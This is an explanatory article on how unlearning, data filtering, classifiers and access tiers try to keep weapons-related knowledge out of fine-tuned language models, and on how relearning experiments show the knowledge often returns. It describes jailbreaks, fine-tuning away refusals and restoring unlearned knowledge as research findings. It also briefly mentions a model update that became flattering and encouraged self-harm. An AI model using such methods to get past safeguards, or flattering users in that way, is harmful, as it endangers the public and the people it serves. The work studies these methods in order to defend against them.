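# Whether unlearning and access tiers keep hazardous knowledge out of fine-tuned AI models

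## What is being kept out, and by what means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which covers biological and chemical weapons, nuclear physics or breaking into computers. A capable model can therefore end up with hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. To try to keep this knowledge from most users, developers train models to refuse requests for it, screen what users send and receive, remove it from a trained model, or leave it out of the training text. Some reserve the fuller version of a model for users they have approved. The differences between these measures matter most once a user can train the model further or has a copy of it.

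Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine laboratory might ask it as part of its ordinary work. An anonymous user might ask it in the same words, as one of a series of innocent-looking questions that together amount to a request the model would have refused. The developer must either deny the laboratory a useful tool or answer the anonymous user too. Reading the question more carefully doesn't help, because whether it is harmful depends on who is asking and why.

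### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, the first stage of training (pre-training) takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In this stage, the model mostly learns to predict the next piece of a text. A fact gets into the weights because it makes some text easier to predict, not because someone enters it.

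Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pre-training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and mixed in invented passages on subjects like the fortieth government of Mars, which the model could not have seen before. Each time the model trained on a passage, it gave the right words a higher probability, but part of that gain faded as training moved on to other text. On this account, a model retains a fact when the fact comes up often enough for the gains to exceed the fading, which would explain why models are poor at rare facts. The gain from each exposure was largest for the exact sentence, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for conclusions that drew on several sentences.

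*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge from memorisation. A model may have memorised a sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France, but it knows the fact only if it can use it in wordings it never saw. The concern about virology is with knowledge in this sense, so stopping a model from reciting particular papers would do little to address it.

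Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a pre-trained model into a helpful assistant, and their customers use it to adapt a model to a speciality, such as reading radiological images. It changes the model's existing weights but seems to leave most stored facts where they were. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning. They gave each model pairs of simple statements, one true and one false, and copied internal states from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one. Where a copy shifted the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", they took that location to hold the relevant fact. For the Llama-3.1-8B family, the maps of these locations before and after fine-tuning correlated at about 0.98 to 0.998.

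The internal pattern associated with refusing, however, had changed a great deal. The finished Llama model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests, but only 1 when the researchers cancelled that pattern. The study used small models and simple facts (which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger), so the result may not fully apply to virology in a leading model. Still, it suggests that a developer can add or lose refusals without much changing what the model knows.

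Adding new facts by fine-tuning is harder. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on new people, which quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the original ones. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) points to growing evidence that what a model partly learned in pre-training affects how it responds to fine-tuning, and that rare facts remain difficult to learn even with extensive fine-tuning. If that holds for hazardous knowledge too, fine-tuning should bring out what the weights already contain more readily than it adds what they lack. So it matters a great deal whether a measure removes the virology from the weights or only keeps it out of the model's answers.

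### Four measures and what each one changes

Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge, of virology for example, in the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests, or rewards it for declining. Since the model has only the conversation to go on, it cannot verify whether a user who claims to work at a vaccine laboratory really does.

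Input and output classifiers are separate programs, usually models themselves, that read the user's request and the draft answer and can block either one. The developer can update them quickly and without changing the model's weights. Wybitul mentions two weaknesses. Classifiers must run fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they guard, and an attacker can exploit the gap. They also wrongly refuse some queries, around 0.5 per cent in the case of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

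Unlearning changes the trained weights, so that the model no longer shows chosen knowledge. It starts from a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the material it should keep. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define the goal by comparison with an ideal. Let p* stand for the answers of a model retrained from the start without the forget set. Unlearning then looks for the model whose answers, p_u, come closest:

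p_u = arg min D(p, p*)

Here D measures the distance between two sets of answers, and p ranges over whatever the method can reach. Retraining a large model for each request costs too much, so the methods approximate. The most direct one runs training backwards on the forget set, which makes the model worse at predicting that material, and adds a second term to protect the rest:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

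L_forget is the ordinary training error with its sign reversed, and λ sets how strongly the method protects performance on the retain set. Other methods scramble the model's internal response to the topic, or train it to say that it doesn't know. Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or only suppress it, in which case the model may still have the knowledge but acts as if it didn't. They add that many methods intended to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it.

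The forget set is also hard to define. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider unlearning best suited to privacy requests, where someone can identify the records to remove. No one can list the records that make up a capability in virology. They argue that even after successful unlearning, a model may rebuild what it lost by recombining the harmless knowledge it kept, and that removing more knowledge to prevent this makes the model less useful to the laboratory.

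In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous text before the model is first trained, to keep the model from learning it. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, point out that this depends on finding nearly all the text that gives rise to a capability, and that a developer who discovers a gap afterwards must retrain the model at great expense. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that filtering can miss a little, since a model mostly forgets a fact it sees only once or twice. But the Martian government in their study appeared nowhere else in the training text, whereas real virology is covered in a large literature whose parts support one another.

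Siddiqui and colleagues also want to separate two aims that developers usually pursue together. Alignment means trying to make a model follow human intentions and values, which depends on context because an answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere. Capability control sets hard limits on what a model can do, regardless of context or attempts to get round them. An aligned model might decline the anonymous user's question because it looks suspicious, while a model under capability control would be unable to answer it.

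Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections to such limits. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would not need them. They reply that attackers exploit such a model's sensitivity to context, for instance by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to remove cleanly. They partly accept this, but argue that making the knowledge harder and more expensive to recover still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited money and skill. That seems fair, though a limit that applies in every context also restricts legitimate users such as vaccine laboratories.

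### Three levels of user access

How many of the four measures stand in a user's way depends on what the user can do to the model.

| What the user can do | Refusal training | Classifiers | Unlearning | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts only | In force | In force | In force | In force |
| Fine-tune through a company's service | May wear away | In force | May reverse | Gap remains unless the user's data fill it |
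| Hold the weights | User can train it out | Gone | May reverse, with nobody watching | Gap remains unless the user's data fill it |

Someone who can only send prompts faces all of the developer's safeguards and cannot alter the model's weights. They may still get past the safeguards by writing jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass them), splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, or pasting in documents that supply knowledge the model lacks.

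Customers of a company's fine-tuning service upload their own training data, and the company trains and runs the model. The customers never see the weights, and the company's classifiers can stay in place. Refusal training is less secure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which even well-meant fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour, and notes that several of the demonstrations used companies' own services.

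Companies have added checks in response. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models of the GPT-4o generation, the company screens the customer's data before training and tests the new model in a simulated conversation afterwards. A failure at either point stops the job or blocks the model's release to the customer. The listed harms are violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, but not knowledge of biology. OpenAI ran a similar check in 2025. In a test reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the job log recorded an evaluation against the company's usage policies before the new model became available.

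OpenAI is narrowing this middle level of access. Its *Deprecations* page records that on May 7, 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On July 2 it did the same for organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and after January 6, 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The page gives no reason for the change.

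Someone who holds a model's weights, however, can run it without the classifiers and fine-tune away its refusal training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a thief could in principle take those of a closed one. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer can't see what people do with the weights or take them back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

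The only protection left is for the weights themselves to lack the hazardous knowledge. For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for open-weight models. Unlearning would also help if it truly removed knowledge. Neither defence is permanent. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make this burdensome. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights. It is a matter of degree, and depends on how much data, skill and computing power an attacker needs.

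### Two forms of access tier

An access tier is meant to distinguish the laboratory from the anonymous user, which none of the four measures can do. It gives approved users capabilities or looser safeguards that the developer denies to others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) models the approval step on the "know-your-customer" checks that banks use against money laundering, with proof of identity and a policy on which uses qualify. Wybitul's scheme requires stronger proof for riskier requests, such as an identity check for some laboratory protocols and a biosafety certificate for the question about viral surface proteins. The burden on ordinary users looks small, since Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

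Developers can build such a tier in two ways. One is to run a single model for everybody and loosen the safeguards for approved accounts. When the laboratory asks its question, the classifier flags the topic, but the system finds a certificate on file and allows the answer. An anonymous user who asks the same question gets a refusal. This method is cheap, and the developer can adjust it account by account. But the model still contains the virology knowledge, so an anonymous user who jailbreaks it gets the same answer as the laboratory.

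The other way is to give different users models trained on different knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call the set of capabilities switched on in one version of a model its capability profile, and describe separately trained models with different profiles as a "gold standard" for access control. The laboratory would get a model trained on virology, and the anonymous user would get one trained without it. A jailbreak of the second model would elicit little knowledge of virology. This approach is expensive because each profile needs its own training run and deployment. Four restricted fields allow sixteen combinations, though a developer would be unlikely to need them all. Wybitul judges the approach impractical for the same reason, and both papers explore cheaper approximations within a single model.

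Both forms fail if the anonymous user borrows the laboratory's account, and both leave a full set of weights, including the virology knowledge, on the developer's servers. Protection for the vaccine laboratory's question, and for more dangerous ones, therefore depends on whether knowledge removed from a model stays removed after fine-tuning, and on whether access tiers keep unapproved users from fine-tuning the fuller model or obtaining its weights.

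## How tests tell removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

An unlearned model that answers a virology question wrongly may have lost the fact or may only have stopped producing it. To find out which, researchers test the model, train it further and test it again. Ideally they also compare it with a model that never learned the material. Many researchers use the same public set of questions.

### The WMDP questions

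*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The total was 4,157 in an earlier version of the paper. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost over $200,000 to develop.

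WMDP is a proxy test for hazardous knowledge. A public list of questions and answers about building a weapon would help people build one, so Li and colleagues asked instead about closely related knowledge. Some questions cover precursors, such as published research on making existing viruses more transmissible. Others cover neighbouring topics in chemistry or single components of a cyberweapon. Experts removed any question they considered too sensitive.

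All this assumes that proxy knowledge and hazardous knowledge increase and decrease together. Li and colleagues checked this for biology with 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is reassuring, but it covers only one field and one unlearning method. A method tuned to lower scores on the public questions might lower scores on the withheld ones by less.

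Each question has four possible answers, one of them correct, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge and picks at random will score about 25 per cent. Li and colleagues take whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version on a UK government site, has the model write out its chosen letter instead. Either way, the score is the share of correct answers. For comparison, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of about 86 per cent for two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6 per cent of the biology questions and 1.7 per cent of the chemistry ones. These refusal rates are low, but a model that refused more often could score poorly even if it still had the knowledge.

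### Multiple-choice and cloze scores

Multiple-choice scores can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. Three language models that saw the four answers but not the question scored between 50 and 55 per cent. In one question that all three got right, about what an enzyme does when influenza viruses multiply, the correct answer is the longest and most detailed.

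O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, which left 868. A model they trained on ordinary text scored 73 per cent on the guessable questions and 43 per cent on the rest. It would have scored 53 per cent on the full set, more than twice the chance level, but much of that margin would have come from questions that models can answer without reading them.

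Fill-in scoring, which researchers call cloze scoring, takes the list of choices away. The model sees only the question. The researcher then works out how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as its choice. Long answers are less probable simply because they contain more words, so the score corrects for length:

score(a) = (1 / |a|) × log p(a | question)

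Here p(a | question) is the probability the model gives to answer a, and |a| is the answer's length. Random guessing would still score 25 per cent, but the model can no longer compare the answers or spot the odd one out. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that don't work in this form, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, and kept 1,076.

Cloze and multiple-choice tests can give conflicting results for the same model. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on text after filtering out material related to biological threats. These models scored at chance on the cloze questions but at 34 to 35 per cent on multiple choice, even with the guessable questions removed, probably because they could still rule out implausible options. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to a topic, did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice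 and slightly worse on cloze, so which safeguard looks better can depend on the test format. Cloze scores can also be wrong, since a model may have learned a fact but assign a low probability to the test's wording of it.

A low score might also mean that a model is bad at multiple-choice tests. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave an ordinary model and a filtered one extra practice on general multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them remained. They concluded that the filtered model most likely scored lower because it lacked the knowledge.

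### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Both formats measure only a model's output. According to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that change a model's weights generally rely on the assumption that answers to a set of test questions are enough to reveal any leftover knowledge.

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out the right answers from an unlearned model. The probes did barely better than chance, and they took this as a sign that the knowledge was not merely masked. The Center for AI Safety, in an announcement also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

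Deeb and Roger (2024) questioned this kind of evidence in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* A probe reads the activations that a question produces, but the weights can hold a fact that those activations don't show. They point out that probes also do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, the method in the published version of Li and colleagues' paper, yet people have extracted the knowledge from those models with jailbreaks.

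They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the model had learned that date. If unlearning truly removes the date, the weights afterwards should look the same in both cases, apart from the random variation in any training run. In symbols:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for the weights after it. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can rerun history to check this directly, so Deeb and Roger built a test that approximates it:

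1. Unlearn a set of facts that are no help in guessing one another. In one of their sets, the facts include the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year *Pac-Man* came out (1980).
2. Divide the facts at random into five parts and retrain the unlearned model on four of them.
3. Test the model on the fifth part, which the retraining left out.
4. Put the original model through the same retraining and the same test, for comparison.

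Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, with three unlearning methods. They used three sets of facts that the model had learned in pre-training: the dates of historical events, general exam questions, and a reduced version of WMDP. Many WMDP questions rely on the same information, so they cut its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. They also left out chemistry. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the original model's score.

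This result is hard to explain unless the facts were still in the weights. The retraining data did not contain the release date of *Pac-Man*, and nobody can work it out from the year Juan Carlos took the throne. Guessing would give the right answer only a quarter of the time. It seems that unlearning taught the model to avoid answering questions about the whole set of facts, and that retraining on four-fifths of the set undid the avoidance for the rest too.

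Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, then took a model that had never seen them and retrained it on four-fifths of the list. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest, so the retraining itself taught it very little about the others. In the second, they deliberately hid the knowledge by teaching the birth years to the first half of a model's layers and then applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 per cent.

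The first of these checks covers only invented birthdays, because Deeb and Roger had no copy of Llama 3 that had never read about viruses or hacking. Facts about viruses are also connected in ways that random birthdays aren't. Some of the recovery on WMDP could therefore be new learning, but this seems unlikely to account for most of it because they aggressively removed overlapping questions.

Some researchers find it convenient to test unlearning by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and then checking whether a method removes them. When Deeb and Roger did this with birthdays, the recovery rate for two of their three methods was below 35 per cent, far lower than for facts from pre-training. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, such tests overstate how well unlearning would work on virology that a model learned in pre-training.

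A failure to recover facts also doesn't prove that they are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training the model on some might not bring back the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, which rules out skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which is hard to split into unrelated pieces, and much of a virologist's lab work is probably similar.

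### Three measures of recovery

Studies report recovery on different scales, and the same result can look quite different from one to the next.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, use unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus the model's accuracy A on the WMDP biology questions:

UE = 1 − A

Random guessing gives 0.75, so that is about the highest value that ignorance alone can produce. A model that scores well above it would be avoiding the right answers, which it could do only if it recognised them in some way. The measure also ignores how much the model knew to begin with, so a weak model that never knew much virology scores high before any unlearning.

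The share of lost accuracy recovered takes the starting point into account:

R = (A_retrained − A_unlearned) / (A_original − A_unlearned)

Deeb and Roger's 88 per cent differs from this share because they divide the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, without subtracting a baseline from either. Guessing alone gives 25 per cent accuracy, so their ratio stays well above zero even when retraining recovers no knowledge.

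Roland and colleagues, whose work on removable modules comes up later, do without multiple choice. They measure a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text from a restricted field such as virology. Each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last, so a small difference in loss can stand for a large difference in training. They therefore convert losses into a compute ratio:

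CR = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(loss of the baseline)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the text. L is a curve fitted to the baseline's loss over training, and its inverse, L⁻¹, gives the point in training at which the baseline reached a given loss. A compute ratio of 0.3 on virology means that the tested model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 30 per cent of the way through training. Ideally the ratio would be 0 for a removed field and at least 1 for everything else. Roland and colleagues measure it before and after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. The compute ratio detects differences that a four-choice test might miss, but a model can become better at predicting virology papers without becoming equally better at answering questions about them.

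In a hypothetical example comparing the two accuracy measures, a model scores 64 per cent on WMDP biology. Unlearning lowers this to 26 per cent, and retraining on separate facts brings it back to 60 per cent. A second model that was never taught the material gets the same retraining.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Unlearning effectiveness | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 0.36 | n/a |
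| After unlearning | 26% | 0.74 | 0% |
| Unlearned, then retrained | 60% | 0.40 | 34/38, or 89% |
| Never taught, same retraining | 35% | 0.65 | n/a |

Unlearning lowered the model's score from 64 to 26 per cent, and retraining raised it to 60 per cent, recovering 34 of the 38 lost points, or 89 per cent. Deeb and Roger's scale instead divides the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. If the original model still scored 64 per cent, the result would be 60/64, or 94 per cent. Random guessing would give 39 per cent on that scale.

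The never-taught model in the last row had nothing to recover, so its rise to 35 per cent came from the retraining, perhaps through related facts or practice with the format. Roughly 9 of the 34 points could have the same source. The other 25 are best explained by knowledge that was still in the weights. If the never-taught model had reached 58 per cent, the same return to 60 would have been almost no evidence of hidden knowledge.

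Researchers rarely compare a model with one that was never taught the material, because training a second model is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues could do so because they had trained matching models with and without the filtered text.

Small tests also add some noise. Deeb and Roger estimate that their accuracies are uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points. In a test of that size, chance could explain the example's gap between 60 and 64 per cent, but not the gap between 35 and 60.

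### The tester's budget

Suppose the retrained model in the example had reached only 30 per cent accuracy. The knowledge might be gone, or the tester might have stopped too early or used the wrong data. A developer wants to know the highest accuracy that any attacker could reach, but a tester can try only some of the possible attacks. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe results like theirs as a lower bound on the worst case. If a test does recover hidden facts, however, a larger budget can't change the conclusion that they were there.

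Fine-tuning budgets also differ between studies. O'Brien and colleagues compared their own fine-tuning with that of ten earlier studies, and the longest run in each ranged from 8 training steps to 10,000. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little without stating how much fine-tuning was tested. Nguyen and colleagues found that their defence held up well against light fine-tuning but broke down under heavier fine-tuning, and they describe it as slowing an attacker down. Roland and colleagues write that their budget "models a limited adversary", and expect that much more data or computing would partly build a capability even in a model that never had it.

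Training data may limit an attacker more than the number of training steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands, whereas good training data on a dangerous subject may be hard to get. Researchers still have a poor understanding of how much data an attacker would need, and of what quality.

### From proxy scores to real harm

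Even if a model fully recovers its WMDP score, that shows only that it can again pick the right answers. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that higher accuracy on the chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons. O'Brien and colleagues add that causing harm with biology may also require interpreting images and using software tools, neither of which WMDP tests.

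A low score does not guarantee safety either, since users can still paste the missing information into a prompt. The questions have been public since March 2024, so later models may have been trained on them, which could raise their scores without adding much real knowledge.

A model's score on hazardous topics can also fall because it has lost harmless knowledge of the same subjects. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning for biosecurity and cybersecurity to Zephyr-7B, a small model, its biology score on WMDP dropped from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, while its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, slipped only from 58.5 to 57.0. The MMLU average concealed a large loss in introductory virology and computer security. A vaccine laboratory would soon notice that loss, but a WMDP score doesn't show it and a general score can easily hide it. Tests of unlearning therefore also have to check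 the harmless subjects closest to the removed material.

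## Fine-tuning experiments on unlearned language models

Most published retraining tests cover three families of unlearning methods. Each family makes a model fail on the forget set in a different way, which affects how much of the failure remains after further training.

### How the three families work

Gradient ascent, the reversed training described earlier, raises the model's loss on the forget set. It has no built-in stopping point because the loss can always go higher. If the developer runs it too long, the model also breaks down on other subjects.

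Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adds a brake. It adapts preference training, in which a model sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. NPO supplies only worse answers, namely the forget set. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss that Ren and colleagues set out for NPO then simplifies to:

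L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a constant. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes the text's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. The push then weakens as the text becomes less likely. With β set to 1, it falls to about 18 per cent of its original strength by the time the text is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. The damage to the rest of the model therefore builds up more slowly than under gradient ascent.

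Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers:

L_RMU = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

In this formula, h(x) is the activity in a chosen layer when the model processes text x, and h₀(x) is the same activity in the original model. The first term pushes the activity for every forget text x_f towards the same random direction u, scaled by c. The second term keeps the activity for retain text x_r close to its original value, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

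Li and colleagues called their first version CUT, for contrastive unlearn tuning. It used a direction intended to represent ignorance of a subject, such as penetration testing. To calculate it, they recorded the model's activity on a prompt saying that it was a novice at the subject and subtracted its activity on a prompt saying that it was an expert. When they tried to jailbreak a CUT model, it produced gibberish.

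### Retraining on the forgotten material

Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning could undo CUT, their unlearning method. They applied CUT to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text until its loss levelled off. The model regained its performance on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. They identified the training text as the retain set in their description of the experiment but as the forget set in the chart caption, so it is unclear whether the model saw the removed material again. They concluded that CUT does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. They had designed it for closed models, where a company can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before anyone uses it.

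Retests on newer models and methods have mostly produced the same result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each unlearned by a different method, on the WMDP biology material. Their scores began between 20 and 34 per cent, and all nine passed 60 per cent once the researchers varied how strongly they trained. In the gentlest runs, the version unlearned with TAR, a method built to withstand retraining, stayed at 31 per cent, so a developer who tested only at that strength would have concluded that TAR worked.

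In *BLADE* (2026), retraining on the forget set also weakened the unlearning by two of the newest methods, BLADE and its rival PDU. The test used TOFU, a collection of invented facts about 200 fictitious authors, which researchers teach to a model and then try to remove.

Retraining on the forget set could also teach a model the material from scratch. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this by retraining on some facts and testing on others. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated that test on Llama-3.1-8B with reduced sets of WMDP questions. The table shows the RMU results.

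| Subject | Original | After RMU | After retraining on other questions | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |

The lower share for biology could mean that RMU permanently removed some of that knowledge. But the model's general score on MMLU fell from 65.1 to 45.5 per cent during the biology unlearning, so the lower share may reflect general damage to the model.

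Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, ran a similar test with facts about celebrities, on Llama and Qwen models of about 3 billion weights. The Llama model correctly answered 92 per cent of the questions about the forget set before unlearning and none after. Retraining on part of the forget set raised the score on the rest to as much as 76 per cent for RMU and 73 per cent for gradient ascent. NPO reached only 19 per cent, which is no sign of recovered knowledge because guessing would give about a third.

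*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduces the JensUn method, is the clearest exception. The researchers unlearned facts on five topics, retrained the model on two of them and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly early on and 9 of 60 after much longer training. Within a single topic, retraining on half of the questions brought back only one of the other ten answers. These tests are small and cover facts much narrower than a field like virology, but they show that recovery isn't automatic.

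### Retraining on related public text

Someone trying to restore hazardous knowledge may not have the forget set, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether ordinary public writing on related subjects would be enough. They unlearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, mainly by gradient ascent, and then fine-tuned the models on general information that did not contain the answers to the test questions. Both models are now old.

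The test used 70 WMDP questions with the answer choices removed, so the models had to write their own answers. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. In one case, the average was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after retraining, close to the level before unlearning. In separate runs on Zephyr, NPO lowered the average to 1 and retraining raised it to 5.08, compared with 5.92 for the original model.

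Part of the rise in these grades may come from the model writing proper sentences again. The grader judged how relevant an answer was to the question, so an unlearned model that writes gibberish will get a very low mark whatever it knows. Hu and colleagues easily restored the multiple-choice score of a model unlearned with RMU, but couldn't get the model to complete sentences on the subject.

They also ran an experiment in which it is easier to check whether the model kept the knowledge. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about the main characters. The model began to reproduce passages from the book word for word. Those passages were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have retained them through unlearning.

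*BLUR* (2025), a set of unlearning tests, compared retraining texts that were more or less closely related to the forgotten subject. All of them partly reversed the unlearning, and the more closely related texts reversed more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes that closer texts have a greater effect. The collections of text in *BLUR* differed in size, so models trained on the larger ones received more training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training and recorded its best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text reversed the unlearning about as much as text about the books.

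An experiment with the TOFU benchmark suggests that the form of the training sentences matters more than their subject. It used a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned the names of ten fictitious authors. Training on similarly worded questions about other authors brought back more of the names than training on further facts about the same ten. The model seems to have learned, in part, to avoid a kind of question. However, it had originally learned about these authors through fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over fully to virology.

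### Retraining on text without the removed knowledge

The most revealing kind of test uses training text that contains nothing that could help the model recover the hazardous knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known version, again on Zephyr-7B, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training on the same topics, measuring accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. They retrained each model on a small sample of either the forget set or the retain set.

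| Safeguard | Biology score before retraining | After forget-set sample | After retain-set sample | MMLU before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | n/a | n/a | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

The two samples differed in size, so comparing the columns doesn't show which kind of text works better. RMU, then the leading method for hazardous knowledge, resisted fine-tuning no better than refusal training, which isn't meant to remove anything. NPO resisted it best but lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. With a larger retain-set sample, all three models fully recovered the hazardous knowledge.

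Łucki and colleagues call the retain set unrelated to the removed knowledge. The two sets don't overlap, but the retain set includes general biology, which is a related subject. They also tested fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which have very little to do with hazardous biology, and concluded that fine-tuning on unrelated information undoes unlearning.

Later evidence is less uniform. Yang and colleagues retrained their celebrity models on general instructions, and the Llama versions' scores rose from zero to between 14 and 33 per cent. Those scores are no better than guessing, so the models had stopped avoiding the right answers but may not have known them. One Qwen model, unlearned by gradient ascent, reached 64 per cent, which guessing can't explain. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, a model unlearned with a version of NPO designed to resist retraining rose to 58 per cent on the paper's measure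 after training on well-known facts from other fields.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) tests RMU again, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and compares how much its WMDP score recovers after harmful and harmless retraining. An extra training stage after unlearning reduced recovery in both cases.

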